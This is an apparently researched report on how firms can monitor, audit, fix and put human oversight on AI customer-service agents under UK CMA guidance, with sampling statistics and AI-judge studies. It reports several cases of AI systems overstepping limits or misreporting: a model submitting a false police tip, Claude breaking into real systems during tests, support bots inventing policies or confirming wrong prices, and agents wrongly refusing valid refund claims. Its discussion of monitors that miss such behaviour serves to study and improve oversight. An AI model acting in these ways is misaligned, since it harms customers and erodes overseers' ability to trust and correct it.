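Customer-service managers often track how fast an agent closes cases, how many it closes without staff and how customers rate the conversation. All of these measures can look good while the agent is refusing valid claims. A refusal takes one message, whereas finding out whether a lining was badly sewn may take several questions, a photograph and a transfer to staff. If a customer gives up, the case may also be counted as one the agent closed without staff.

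Satisfaction scores are averages, and a few wronged customers barely change them. Suppose ten of the retailer's 2,000 daily decisions are wrongful refusals. If those ten customers all give one star out of five and the other 1,990 give 4.5 on average, the day's score is 4.48. The effect may be smaller still, because a customer who doesn't know that the law entitles them to a repair may rate the agent highly for a prompt and friendly reply.

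Complaints have a similar weakness, since people complain only if they suspect something is wrong. They are still more useful than ratings because each one gives staff a specific case to check. The CMA wants firms to review complaints and feedback alongside the agent's replies to customers.

### What the audit log has to record

To monitor a live agent, a firm needs an audit log, a record of what the agent saw, decided and did. The CMA includes "strong audit logs" among the safeguards in its example of a personal shopping agent, and links them to showing that the firm acted swiftly on problems, but it does not specify what the logs should contain. A reasonable standard for a refund agent is that someone new to the case could work out from the log what the right decision was and where the agent went wrong.

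That person would need the full conversation, including any photographs, and the order details as they were when the agent read them, because staff may later correct a delivery date. They would also need to know which versions of the returns terms, the instructions and the model were in use. Otherwise the retailer cannot identify which customers an outdated policy affected, or tell whether the problem began when the supplier changed the model.

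The log should list each action with its time and result. If the agent promises a refund and the payment system rejects it, the failed payment appears in the list of actions but not in the transcript, which shows a satisfied customer. The log should also include any consent the customer gave, any request to speak to a person, and later events such as a complaint or a reversed decision. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping because the customer may have relied on it, but it is weak evidence of what caused the decision. Language models can give plausible reasons that had no influence on their output.

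A retailer that buys a ready-made agent may have to negotiate for these records, because the supplier stores many of them. The log will also contain personal data, some of it sensitive, so the retailer must decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

### How many conversations to review

A program can check dates and amounts in every case, but people have to judge the rest. A retailer is unlikely to pay them to read 2,000 conversations a day, so it has to choose which ones they read.

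The simplest choice is a random sample. As in tests before launch, if the error rate is p, the chance that n cases include at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose 0.5% of refund decisions are wrong, which for this retailer means ten a day. A sample of 200 then has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. If staff review 200 cases a day, they reach 600 after three days, by which time the agent has made about 30 wrong decisions.

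Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. One wrong decision in a sample of 200 gives an estimated error rate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.75%. For this retailer, that range runs from one wrong decision every four days to 55 a day.

Errors also tend to cluster. In the CMA's refund example, the agent does not always take account of the shop's extended returns policy. Suppose 2% of requests fall under that policy, and the agent gets 25% of those wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is still 0.5% (0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005), so a random sample of 200 still has only a 63% chance of including an error. If staff instead draw 11 cases from the extended-returns group alone, the chance is about 96% (1 − 0.75^11), slightly higher than with 600 random cases.

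Checking 11 cases instead of 600 saves a lot of staff time. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that their human reviewers reviewed 10 to 15 conversations in a working day of about six hours. At that pace, one person would need at least 40 working days for 600 cases and about one day for 11. Checking a refund should be faster, because those reviewers scored 12 measures and traced speech-recognition errors.

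Targeted review finds faults only in the groups that somebody thought to check, so the retailer also needs some random sampling. It could mostly review refusals, claims close to a time limit, reports of faulty goods and requests from the first days after a change to the model or the policy, and pick the remaining cases at random. When it calculates the overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its share of all requests. If three of the 11 extended-returns cases are wrong, the error rate for that group is 27%, but the group makes up only 2% of requests, so it adds about 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

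In after-the-fact review, a reviewer checks a selection of the agent's completed actions. All the figures above assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer misses one in five, the chance of finding an error in 600 random cases falls from 95% to 91%. The CMA asks for "someone with appropriate experience" to review the exchanges. For refunds, that should mean someone who knows the statutory rights and the shop's own terms, and who can open the order record.

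### Using a second AI to screen conversations

A second AI model, which researchers call an AI judge, can read every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to staff. Several groups compared AI judges with people in 2025 and 2026, and the results depended heavily on the question the judge had to answer.

Judges do well on narrow questions when they have something to check the answer against. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the judge had a reference answer for each question and agreed with people on whether the agent's answer was right in about 93% of 300 cases. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) used a judge to check whether summaries of 522 customer-support cases covered the customer's issue, recorded what the company's representative had promised and were true to the conversation. The judge agreed with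 an expert auditor more than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. However, it was assessing summaries, and a summary can be accurate even when the representative's refusal it describes was unlawful.

Spotting broken rules is closer to what a retailer needs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, the judge and the human annotators agreed on whether a response broke a given rule 86.7% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

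Agreement drops when the categories become finer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when a user disagrees with them. When the judge sorted what happened to the model's original claim into four categories, kappa was 0.52 between judge and human, and only 0.54 between two humans. Where the two humans agreed, the judge matched them in 44.9% of cases. That figure rose to 85.2% when the only choice was whether the model kept or dropped its claim. A retailer will therefore probably get better results by asking a judge whether the agent stated the right deadline than by asking it to grade legal compliance from one to five.

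The evidence most relevant to refunds is less encouraging. Singh and colleagues had people and two AI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, score 242 voice conversations. Of the 120 retail conversations, 98 concerned returns, exchanges, changes or cancellations. People and models gave similar scores for efficiency. But in retail, the models' average scores for whether customers achieved their goal despite speech-recognition errors were 1.5 to 2.6 times as high as the human average, and their scores for user experience were about twice as high. People also recorded more safety events than the models did, especially in telecoms. The study compares averages, so it does not show how often a model and a person disagreed about the same conversation, and the human reviewers differed widely on goal achievement. Still, a retailer that relied on such a model's scores could easily overestimate how many customers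 achieved their goal.

Tone seems to be easier for automated judges to assess. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that they agreed most closely with people on empathy and respectful tone. This does little to help a firm find wrongful refusals, which can be both empathetic and respectful.

Newer models have overtaken most of the judges in these studies and may do better. A retailer should still check its judge against its own reviewers, because even a judge with a good agreement rate raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time about both correct and incorrect decisions. Each day it flags nine of the ten wrong decisions and 199 of the 1,990 correct ones, so staff read 208 conversations to find nine errors. That is far better than reading 208 at random, which would contain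 about one error, but 96% of the flags are false alarms and reviewers may stop taking them seriously.

A judge that works from the same outdated returns policy as the agent will also miss every mistake the policy causes. The retailer should give the judge the correct terms and the order record, and have staff read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

Screening can fail even earlier if some conversations never reach the judge. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent's search to find the tests that might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found another break-in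 among them, from January. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that it flagged. A retailer can guard against the same gap by checking that the judge receives as many conversations as the agent held, including phone calls and abandoned chats.

### What triggers an alarm, and who receives it

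Some events justify an alarm the first time they happen, such as a refund to a card that wasn't used for the order, a second refund for the same item, or a customer asking for a person three times without reaching one. Other faults show up only as a change in the figures, and whether anyone notices them depends on how the retailer groups its cases.

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and normally refuses 10% of them, or 200. Chance alone makes the daily number vary with a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9). A common rule is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the average, which here is about 240 refusals. If the agent starts wrongly refusing ten extended-returns customers a day, the average rises only to 210, and the alarm will rarely go off.

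The same fault is obvious if the retailer counts extended-returns requests separately. The agent receives 40 of these a day and normally refuses an average of four, so an alarm set three standard deviations above that average would go off at ten refusals. With the fault, the agent refuses an average of 14 a day and triggers the alarm on more than nine days in ten, while an agent without the fault would trigger it about once in 200 days. Real requests vary more than this, for example after Christmas, so the retailer would have to adjust the limits to fit its own records.

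The alarm should go to a named person who can stop the agent or take away its power to refuse claims, with a deputy for nights and weekends. A manager judged on speed and cost is a poor choice as the only recipient, because investigating the alarm may make both look worse. In its example of a shopping agent, the CMA calls for "clear processes to escalate and resolve issues", and deciding in advance who gets the alarm is a large part of that.

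### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

One well-documented monitoring failure occurred during Anthropic's internal use of its own model, not in a consumer service. At 11.27 pm on Saturday 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description.

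Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The harm was small because the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

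Waiting for complaints would not have exposed the false tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until the company told them, and only then found it in the website's records. An alarm for every form the model submitted to an outside website could have caught it that night. A rule that allowed only listed actions could also have caught it, whereas a list of prohibited actions covers only what its writer foresaw. A retailer whose agent wrongly refused ten customers a day would have turned away 720 of them in 72 days.

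### What the CMA leaves firms to decide

The CMA doesn't specify how often firms should make these checks, how many cases they should check or what error rate is acceptable. The number of cases depends on the error rate a firm wants to be able to detect. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, it needs to check about 3,000 random cases if the error rate is 0.1%, or about 600 if it is 0.5%. The interval between checks determines how many customers an error can affect before the firm looks for it. An error that affects ten customers a day would affect 70 between weekly checks and 300 between monthly ones.

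A small business needs as large a sample as a big one. A shop with 20 refund requests a day takes a month to receive 600, so reading only some of them would delay the discovery of a fault further. But the shop can read all 20, which at five minutes each takes less than two hours a day.

Choosing a tolerable error rate is the hardest part. Consumer law does not allow a business to refuse some percentage of valid claims, yet neither staff nor software will get every case right. A firm could use the error rate of the staff who previously did the work, which would fit the CMA's principle that the same rules apply to people and AI agents. That works only if the firm measured its staff's errors, and it may be too lenient. An agent could match the staff's overall error rate of 0.5% and still give the wrong decision to a quarter of the customers who rely on the extended returns policy. A firm would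 therefore do better to set a separate limit for each type of request, and a stricter one for wrongful refusals than for overpayments.

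## How quickly must faults be fixed, and what counts as a fix?

The CMA tells firms to "act quickly" once they realise that an agent isn't performing as expected and that this could break consumer law. Its wording includes "potentially non-compliant outcomes", so a retailer that finds three doubtful refusals in a sample shouldn't wait for a lawyer to confirm that they were unlawful.

The CMA doesn't say how many hours or days count as quick. Lawmakers can set a time limit, as California has for customers stuck with a chatbot. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect these Californian customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A single limit would suit repairs less well, because replacing an outdated returns policy may take minutes, while finding out why an agent misapplies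 the right policy to one customer in four could take weeks.

The longer a fault lasts, the more customers it harms. If a fault causes the retailer's agent to make ten wrong refund decisions a day, it can harm up to 300 customers before a monthly review finds it, compared with up to ten before a daily review. With monthly reviews, the average number harmed is about 150 if the fault is equally likely to start on any day. If the agent then keeps running unchanged for two weeks while engineers look for the cause, it will wrong another 140 people.

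The CMA says speed is especially important when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. A week's delay would harm 70 customers at the retailer, but it might harm nobody at a shop with the same error rate and 20 requests a day, which would wrong one customer every ten days. Vulnerable customers often lose more. Someone who needed an £80 refund to buy food may have borrowed the money by the time the shop corrects its mistake. People who are ill or in distress may also be less likely to challenge a refusal, so complaints may take longer to expose the fault.

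### Stopping the mistakes before repairing the agent

A retailer can usually stop the harm before it understands the cause. If the agent is mishandling the extended returns policy, the retailer can stop it from refusing those claims and send them, about 40 a day, to staff. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the CMA, in its research, calls for "effective override mechanisms". One such mechanism would be a switch that a named manager can use without waiting for the supplier.

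Switching off the whole agent is safer when the fault could affect any request, but it leaves staff with 2,000 requests a day. A retailer that has cut its customer-service team may not be able to handle them. It needs a fallback, such as a web form that records the date of each claim so that customers don't miss a deadline while they wait.

"Quickly" can therefore reasonably mean one speed for stopping the harm and a slower one for repairing the fault. Few firms have a good excuse for letting an agent keep refusing valid claims for more than a day after discovering the problem. Once the refusals have stopped, the firm can take longer over a careful repair.

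### Finding the cause

Faults that look alike to customers can need different repairs. In early 2026, shoppers reported that Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket Woolworths, had talked about its "mother", and further testing revealed wrong prices. *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026) attributes the family talk to scripts written years earlier, which a customer's date of birth had probably triggered. The wrong prices pointed to a weak connection with live price data. Woolworths removed the scripts after customers complained, but that would not have corrected the prices.

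*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in live use, where staff choose the repair according to the cause of the fault. If the agent didn't find the relevant passage, staff improve the documents or the search. If a rule is wrong, they edit it. If the agent failed to ask a necessary question, they change its instructions on asking for clarification. If it passed the wrong cases to staff, they give it better examples of when to pass a case on.

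*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that the food-delivery company Meituan runs in seven regions and that can issue refunds. A separate AI model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock and decides whether each confirmed failure came from the agent's model or from something else, such as a written procedure or a software tool. Engineers repair the procedures and tools. For the model's own mistakes, the team finds the first wrong decision in the conversation and retrains the model on a corrected version. Over five rounds, the share of bad cases in inspections fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the new model was replacing.

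These are the company's own figures, and they depend on an AI model's inspections. Few retailers could retrain a model, but any of them can check whether the agent had the right policy, the right delivery date and working tools before blaming the model.

Reading the transcript may not answer that question. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted faulty steps in records of coding agents at work and asked a language model to find them. The model picked the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. A better method is to replay the conversation with one thing changed. If the refund agent still refuses the claim after staff give it the correct policy directly, a missing document was not the only problem.

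### Why a repair can break something else

The CMA suggests "refining prompts or workflows", and a prompt is often the easiest part of an agent to change. However, the model processes all its instructions together, so an instruction written for one type of request can alter its replies to others. For example, if the retailer tells the agent to check the extended returns policy before refusing any claim, the agent might start offering the longer period to customers who don't qualify for it.

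In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) measured this effect on two small models with 30 test cases per task. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data. But when Commey added general rules to the prompt, one model's score for answering from documents with proper citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Both models are old and much weaker than those in current agents, so we can infer little about a modern refund agent from the size of the drop.

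The problem still occurs with much stronger models. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its coding assistant, to keep its replies short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in performance. Performance then dropped by 3% on one test in a broader set, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

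Firms can also have an AI system write the repairs, but it may fail to predict what they will break. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, edits to coding agents' prompts, tools and workflows fixed 148 tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that held up on a second run. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that an AI editor predicted about half of the tasks its changes would fix, but only 11% of those they would break. Refund instructions are simpler than coding tasks, but a retailer would still be unwise to rely on the editor's own prediction that a change is safe.

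Some faults should be fixed by limiting what the chatbot can do, rather than by rewriting its prompt. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small UK business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%. The customer then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled the order. Removing the chatbot's ability to create discount codes would prevent a repeat, whereas a new instruction not to give discounts might fail against the next persistent customer.

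### Retesting and releasing the repair

Before releasing the repaired agent, the business should rerun the old tests and add new ones based on the fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompts or main documents change. The retailer would add to this set some of the extended-returns claims that its agent wrongly refused.

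Showing that a serious fault has become less common takes far fewer test cases than showing that it has gone. An unrepaired agent that gets 25% of extended-returns claims wrong would have only a 4% chance of getting 11 in a row right, so 11 correct answers in a row are good evidence of an improvement. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, the same as before launch.

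The next step is a limited release. Commey advises sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old version if results get worse. For the retailer, 10% of traffic over two days is 400 requests, of which only about eight fall under the extended returns policy. An unrepaired agent would get all eight right about one time in ten. A small release is therefore useful for catching new and obvious faults but is a weak test of whether the original fault is gone. The retailer could instead send every extended-returns claim to the new version and have staff approve each refusal before the customer receives it. At 40 claims a day, it would reach 300 claims in just over a week.

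The retailer should decide before the release what result would make it return to the previous version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends setting such criteria as part of a sequence in which the business replays old cases, releases the change on a small scale, has it independently reviewed and then releases it more widely. Meituan's team also requires a person to approve each new version after it has scored at least as well as the current one in tests and a live comparison has confirmed the result.

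Rolling back an agent can be harder than restoring last week's prompt, because the payment tool may have changed since then or the agent may have stored notes that the old version can't use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that firms should test their rollback procedure in advance. When the old version has the fault, as here, rolling back also means restoring the limits on what the agent may refuse.

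Once the new version is live for everyone, the retailer should keep reviewing extra extended-returns cases for a few weeks. It should also record when the fault began, what caused it, what staff changed to fix it, which tests they ran and who approved the release. The dates in this record will be its best evidence if the CMA later asks whether it acted quickly.

### When the provider changes the model

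An agent can develop a fault even if the retailer has changed nothing. Most agents send each request to a model on the provider's computers, and the provider can change that model, its safety rules or the equipment it runs on. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs in August 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. Customers' software was still sending those requests to the same address as before.

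Chishti and colleagues also ran 25 coding prompts on several Claude models. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign that the model had been changed without notice, but with so few prompts and only three to five runs of each, the difference might equally have been chance. They found clearer differences between named versions, for example in how strictly the models followed formatting instructions.

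Some providers let a deployer keep using a fixed version of a model, identified by its date, which avoids many unexpected changes until the provider retires that version. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that retirement typically comes 12 to 18 months after general release. Moving to the next version also takes time. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tursio, a software company, needed a couple of months to adapt its prompts the first time and reduced that to a couple of weeks with a structured method.

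*Recursive Governance* (2026) is the strictest, requiring a firm to suspend an agent as soon as the provider releases a new version of its model and to reinstate it only after validating it again. That seems excessive for a clothes shop whose agent can still pass refusals to staff. A cheaper precaution is to rerun 300 fixed test requests every night, which would also catch large changes that the provider never announced. This would cost about $48 a night at the $0.16 per request that Devanathan and colleagues measured for one agent design.

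### How firms have handled failures

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam", an AI system, saying that the logouts were deliberate. eWeek quotes the email as calling the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News and that some users cancelled their subscriptions.

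Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell corrected the claim on Reddit within hours and apologised. The company then fixed the bug behind the logouts, announced refunds and began labelling AI replies, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. The labels tell customers that an AI is answering, but they don't stop it from inventing another policy. The invented answer also presented the bug as normal behaviour, so users who believed it had no reason to report the problem.

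Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, had a similar problem in July 2026. Because of a typing error, it emailed a subscriber that the price would change from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, instead of $69.50 for 48. When the customer questioned this, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price and apologised for "unclear messaging". CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* calculates that the price per roll would have risen from $1.38 to $2.90, although the company's founder had told subscribers to expect an increase of "a few dollars".

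The news site SmartCompany reported the exchange. According to *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026), the company said it had "immediately shut down" the agent, sent the customer a correction, and found and addressed the cause. The company gave no date for the agent's return. It was right to stop the agent first, but sending a correction to one customer is enough only if nobody else received the same answer.

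Anthropic's account of Claude Code gives the most exact timings, although that product writes software and doesn't handle customer service. Three changes had made it worse. The company took 34 days to reverse a cut in how long the model reasons, 15 days to fix a bug that made it forget its earlier reasoning, and four days to withdraw the instruction to keep replies short. Users had complained for weeks, and Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic says that the complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the faults. It has since promised broader tests for every change to the prompt and more gradual releases.

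In all three cases, customers' complaints revealed the fault. This is partly because a fault that a firm catches in its own review rarely becomes news.

### Putting things right for customers already harmed

Fixing an agent protects future customers, but it doesn't return money to those whose valid claims the agent has already refused. On refinement, the CMA's guidance tells firms to correct prompts and workflows, but it gives no steps for finding, contacting or repaying the people affected. The guidance mentions compensation only as something a firm might be forced to pay after breaking the law. A retailer could therefore follow the advice on refinement fully and still keep money it owes customers.

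Many of those customers believed the agent, so the retailer has to look for them. If the fault lasted 30 days, the agent refused about 14 extended-returns claims a day, or 420 in all, about 120 of them correctly. At five minutes per case, a member of staff could check all 420 in 35 hours. If the audit log doesn't show which returns terms applied to each order, staff would have to check all 6,300 refusals from that month, which would take 525 hours.

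Staff should also look at abandoned chats about extended returns. Some customers will have passed the 60-day limit since the agent turned them away, and the retailer should treat their claim as made on the day they first asked. Others will have given the coat away or thrown it out, so the retailer will have to decide on a fair payment without getting the coat back.

A billing fault at Anthropic in April 2026 shows what a fuller remedy can look like. A member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_ wrote that everyone affected would get a full refund plus credits worth a month's subscription, and that the company was still emailing them. The employee also admitted that the support process had not been set up to pass such a problem to engineers. A customer in the discussion quoted an earlier support reply saying that the company could not compensate people for technical errors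 that led to incorrect billing. A firm that decides to repay its customers therefore also has to update its support agent, or the agent may keep turning them away.

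## Where is a human needed?

A firm can have a person check an AI agent's work before, during or after the agent acts. With prior approval, the agent prepares an £80 refund but cannot send the money until a member of staff agrees. With live supervision, a member of staff watches conversations as they happen and can take one over or stop the agent. With after-the-fact review, the agent acts alone and staff later check a sample of its decisions. Regulators and software companies call any of these a "human in the loop", so a firm can truthfully claim to have one even if nobody sees a decision before the customer does.

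The timing of human involvement matters most to the customer whose claim the agent gets wrong. Prior approval can catch the error before the customer gets an answer. After-the-fact review helps that customer only if staff happen to pick their case and reverse the decision, so it mainly helps later customers. Live supervision works only if the supervisor notices the error in time, which is hard when an agent can refuse a claim and close the case within seconds.

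### What the CMA asks for

In its guidance, the CMA tells businesses to have a human in the loop who is "actively checking that the AI agent is making correct decisions". The guidance's worked examples suggest something less demanding than checking each decision as the agent makes it, though the quoted words alone could mean that. In all four examples, which cover marketing, refunds, customer queries and deal comparison, "someone with appropriate experience" regularly reviews what the agent has been doing. For refunds, that person reads the agent's exchanges with customers, but nobody approves a refund before it goes out.

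The CMA's research paper mentions prior approval only in its example of a personal shopping agent, which should get "mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions". The CMA doesn't say who should confirm, but it is probably the consumer rather than an employee of the firm, because the agent alerts its user before high-impact or irreversible decisions.

A shop can ask both customers and staff to confirm what an AI agent is about to do. Asking the customer "Shall I cancel the blue coat and refund £80 to your card?" takes no staff time and catches misunderstandings. But only someone who knows the rules can catch a mistake about the law, because a customer who is told their rights have expired usually has no reason to doubt it.

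The CMA probably expects firms to review every agent's work regularly, and to have a person approve decisions in advance where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. A retailer that had a person approve every decision would be doing more than the examples describe. Review alone would match the examples, but the retailer would also have to comply with data protection law, under which checking a sample afterwards doesn't count as human involvement in a decision.

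### What approval costs

If staff take two minutes to approve each of the retailer's 2,000 daily refund decisions, they need about 67 hours a day, the work of roughly nine full-time employees. If staff previously spent six minutes on each request, or 200 hours a day, the agent would still save time, but approvals would use up a third of the saving.

The checking could also cost more than the mistakes it prevented. At £18 an hour including overheads, 67 hours cost about £1,200. If ten of the day's decisions are wrong and each concerns an £80 coat, the mistakes add up to £800. Under consumer law, a shop can't keep a customer's £80 just because checking would have cost more, so the retailer needs a cheaper way to find those ten mistakes.

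If staff have to approve only the riskiest 5% of decisions, they review 100 cases a day, which takes three hours and 20 minutes and costs £60. How many errors they can catch depends on how well the retailer predicts where the agent goes wrong. If six of the day's ten wrong decisions are among those 100 cases, staff have a chance to correct them. If the retailer picked the 100 at random, staff would see only one wrong decision every two days on average. The retailer still needs to review a random sample of the other 1,900 decisions afterwards.

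Refusals are the obvious place to start human review, since a wrongful refusal is the mistake that costs the customer money. The agent refuses about 200 requests a day, twice as many as the 5% limit allows. Many also need more than two minutes, because the approver may have to study a photograph to decide whether a lining tore or was badly sewn. At five minutes each, 200 refusals would take nearly 17 hours. If a program can confirm that half of them are plainly correct, for example because the customer changed their mind a year after delivery, staff would need about eight hours to review the other 100.

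Approval also makes customers wait. If staff work office hours, a request that arrives at 6 pm on Friday waits 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday. The delay does little harm if the request is for a refund, because a shop has up to 14 days after getting the goods back to repay a customer who has cancelled. But it could harm someone trying to cancel a subscription that renews on Sunday.

Live supervision takes almost as much staff time as approving everything. If conversations last six minutes on average and one person can follow four at once, watching all 2,000 takes 50 staff hours a day. Live supervision makes more sense for short periods and small groups, such as the first days after the release of a repaired agent. A retailer could also have its alarms alert a supervisor when a conversation is going badly, for example when the customer has asked for a person twice.

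### Choosing the form of oversight for each task

How closely a person should be involved depends partly on the size of the possible loss, whether the firm can undo the action, the action's legal effect, the number of cases, the customer's vulnerability and how unusual the case is.

Firms need to consider the size of a potential harm together with whether it can be reversed. A firm can correct a wrongly refused refund by paying it later, although the customer goes without the money until then. If a firm wrongly cancels someone's home insurance and their kitchen floods the next day, reinstating the policy may be complicated and the loss could be thousands of pounds. Reviewing decisions afterwards is therefore a poor safeguard against harm that the firm cannot repair.

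An action has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, as when a firm ends a contract. This affects the choice of human oversight because data protection law adds duties when no person is involved in such a decision. A large number of cases makes prior approval expensive, but it also means a single fault can harm many people, so a busy agent needs larger review samples and faster alarms.

Most of these factors depend on the task, so the retailer can settle them in advance.

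| Task | Possible loss to the customer | Can the firm undo it? | Legal effect | Number of cases | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a delivery query | Wasted time or a missed parcel | Usually | Rarely any | Very high | After-the-fact review of a sample |
| Paying a small refund | Little, if the amount is right | Yes | Settles a claim in the customer's favour | High | After-the-fact review, with spending limits |
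| Refusing a refund | The price of the goods | Yes, if the firm finds the mistake | Denies a right the customer may have | Medium | Prior approval by staff, except where a program can confirm the refusal |
| Cancelling a contract at the customer's request | A service they meant to keep | Often | Ends a contract | Medium | Confirmation by the customer, then after-the-fact review |
| Cancelling a contract on the firm's initiative | A service they rely on | Sometimes only in part | Ends a contract | Low | Prior approval by staff |
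| Deciding on credit | Unaffordable debt, or no access to credit | Often only in part | Creates or denies a contract | Varies | Prior approval by trained staff, or an automated decision with legal safeguards |

When a customer asks to cancel, the agent should be able to do it once the customer confirms, without staff approval. Requiring approval could harm a customer who wants to leave. The CMA says that businesses must not make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights, and making them wait two days for a signature does make it difficult. When the firm wants to end the contract, for example because its agent suspects fraud, a person should look at the evidence first because the customer hasn't agreed to the cancellation.

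A general customer-service agent shouldn't make credit decisions. If a retailer offers payment in instalments, its agent can collect the application and pass it to the lender, whose staff and systems are equipped to decide.

Whether a customer is vulnerable or a request is new depends on the individual case. A customer asking about a delivery may mention that the parcel contains a coat for a funeral tomorrow, or someone may request a refund for a gift when the policy doesn't mention gifts. Such cases should go to staff, whichever row of the table they fall in. The agents that Devanathan and colleagues tested often invented an answer when the policy had a gap, so an agent may not recognise these cases. A safer design is for the software around the agent to pass to staff any request for which it cannot find a matching rule.

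Regulators elsewhere also link human involvement to risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Singapore's framework for agents recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. In the UK, the DRCF advises setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. It also warns of "consent fatigue", in which users tire of reading requests and start agreeing automatically. Staff who approve hundreds of similar refunds could easily fall into the same habit, which is another reason to send them fewer cases.

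### Five levels of autonomy

In the foresight paper that it published on 31 March 2026, the DRCF sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy:

- A **tool** does only what someone asks at that moment, such as summarising a document.
- An **assistant** plans a few steps and suggests what to do next, but leaves the person to carry it out.
- An **operator** completes a limited job from start to finish once a person has authorised it, deals with routine exceptions and reports back.
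- A **collaborator** starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions.
- An **autonomous actor** makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps restrained by a budget limit or an off switch.

In March, the DRCF considered the top two levels largely theoretical and placed most working systems at the assistant or operator level. One of its examples is customer-support software that sorts requests before handing them to staff.

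The retailer's agent is an operator when it pays refunds by itself, but closer to an assistant when it has to ask staff before refusing one. The same agent can therefore be at different levels for different tasks, and a firm can change the level of one task without changing the others.

The levels describe an agent's independence, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do. An agent that answers delivery queries and one that cancels insurance policies may both be operators, but the second needs much closer supervision. The paper is also explicitly not a statement of policy. It does report that firms told the DRCF it would be impractical to monitor every step of a system with several agents. They suggested overseeing outputs and outcomes according to risk. That works well for refunds, since the retailer can correct a bad outcome, but less well for irreversible actions, because the harm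 happens before anyone can check the outcome.

### When data protection law requires a person

Consumer law mainly covers whether customers receive what a business owes them, while data protection law also covers how the business makes decisions about people, including whether a human took part.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

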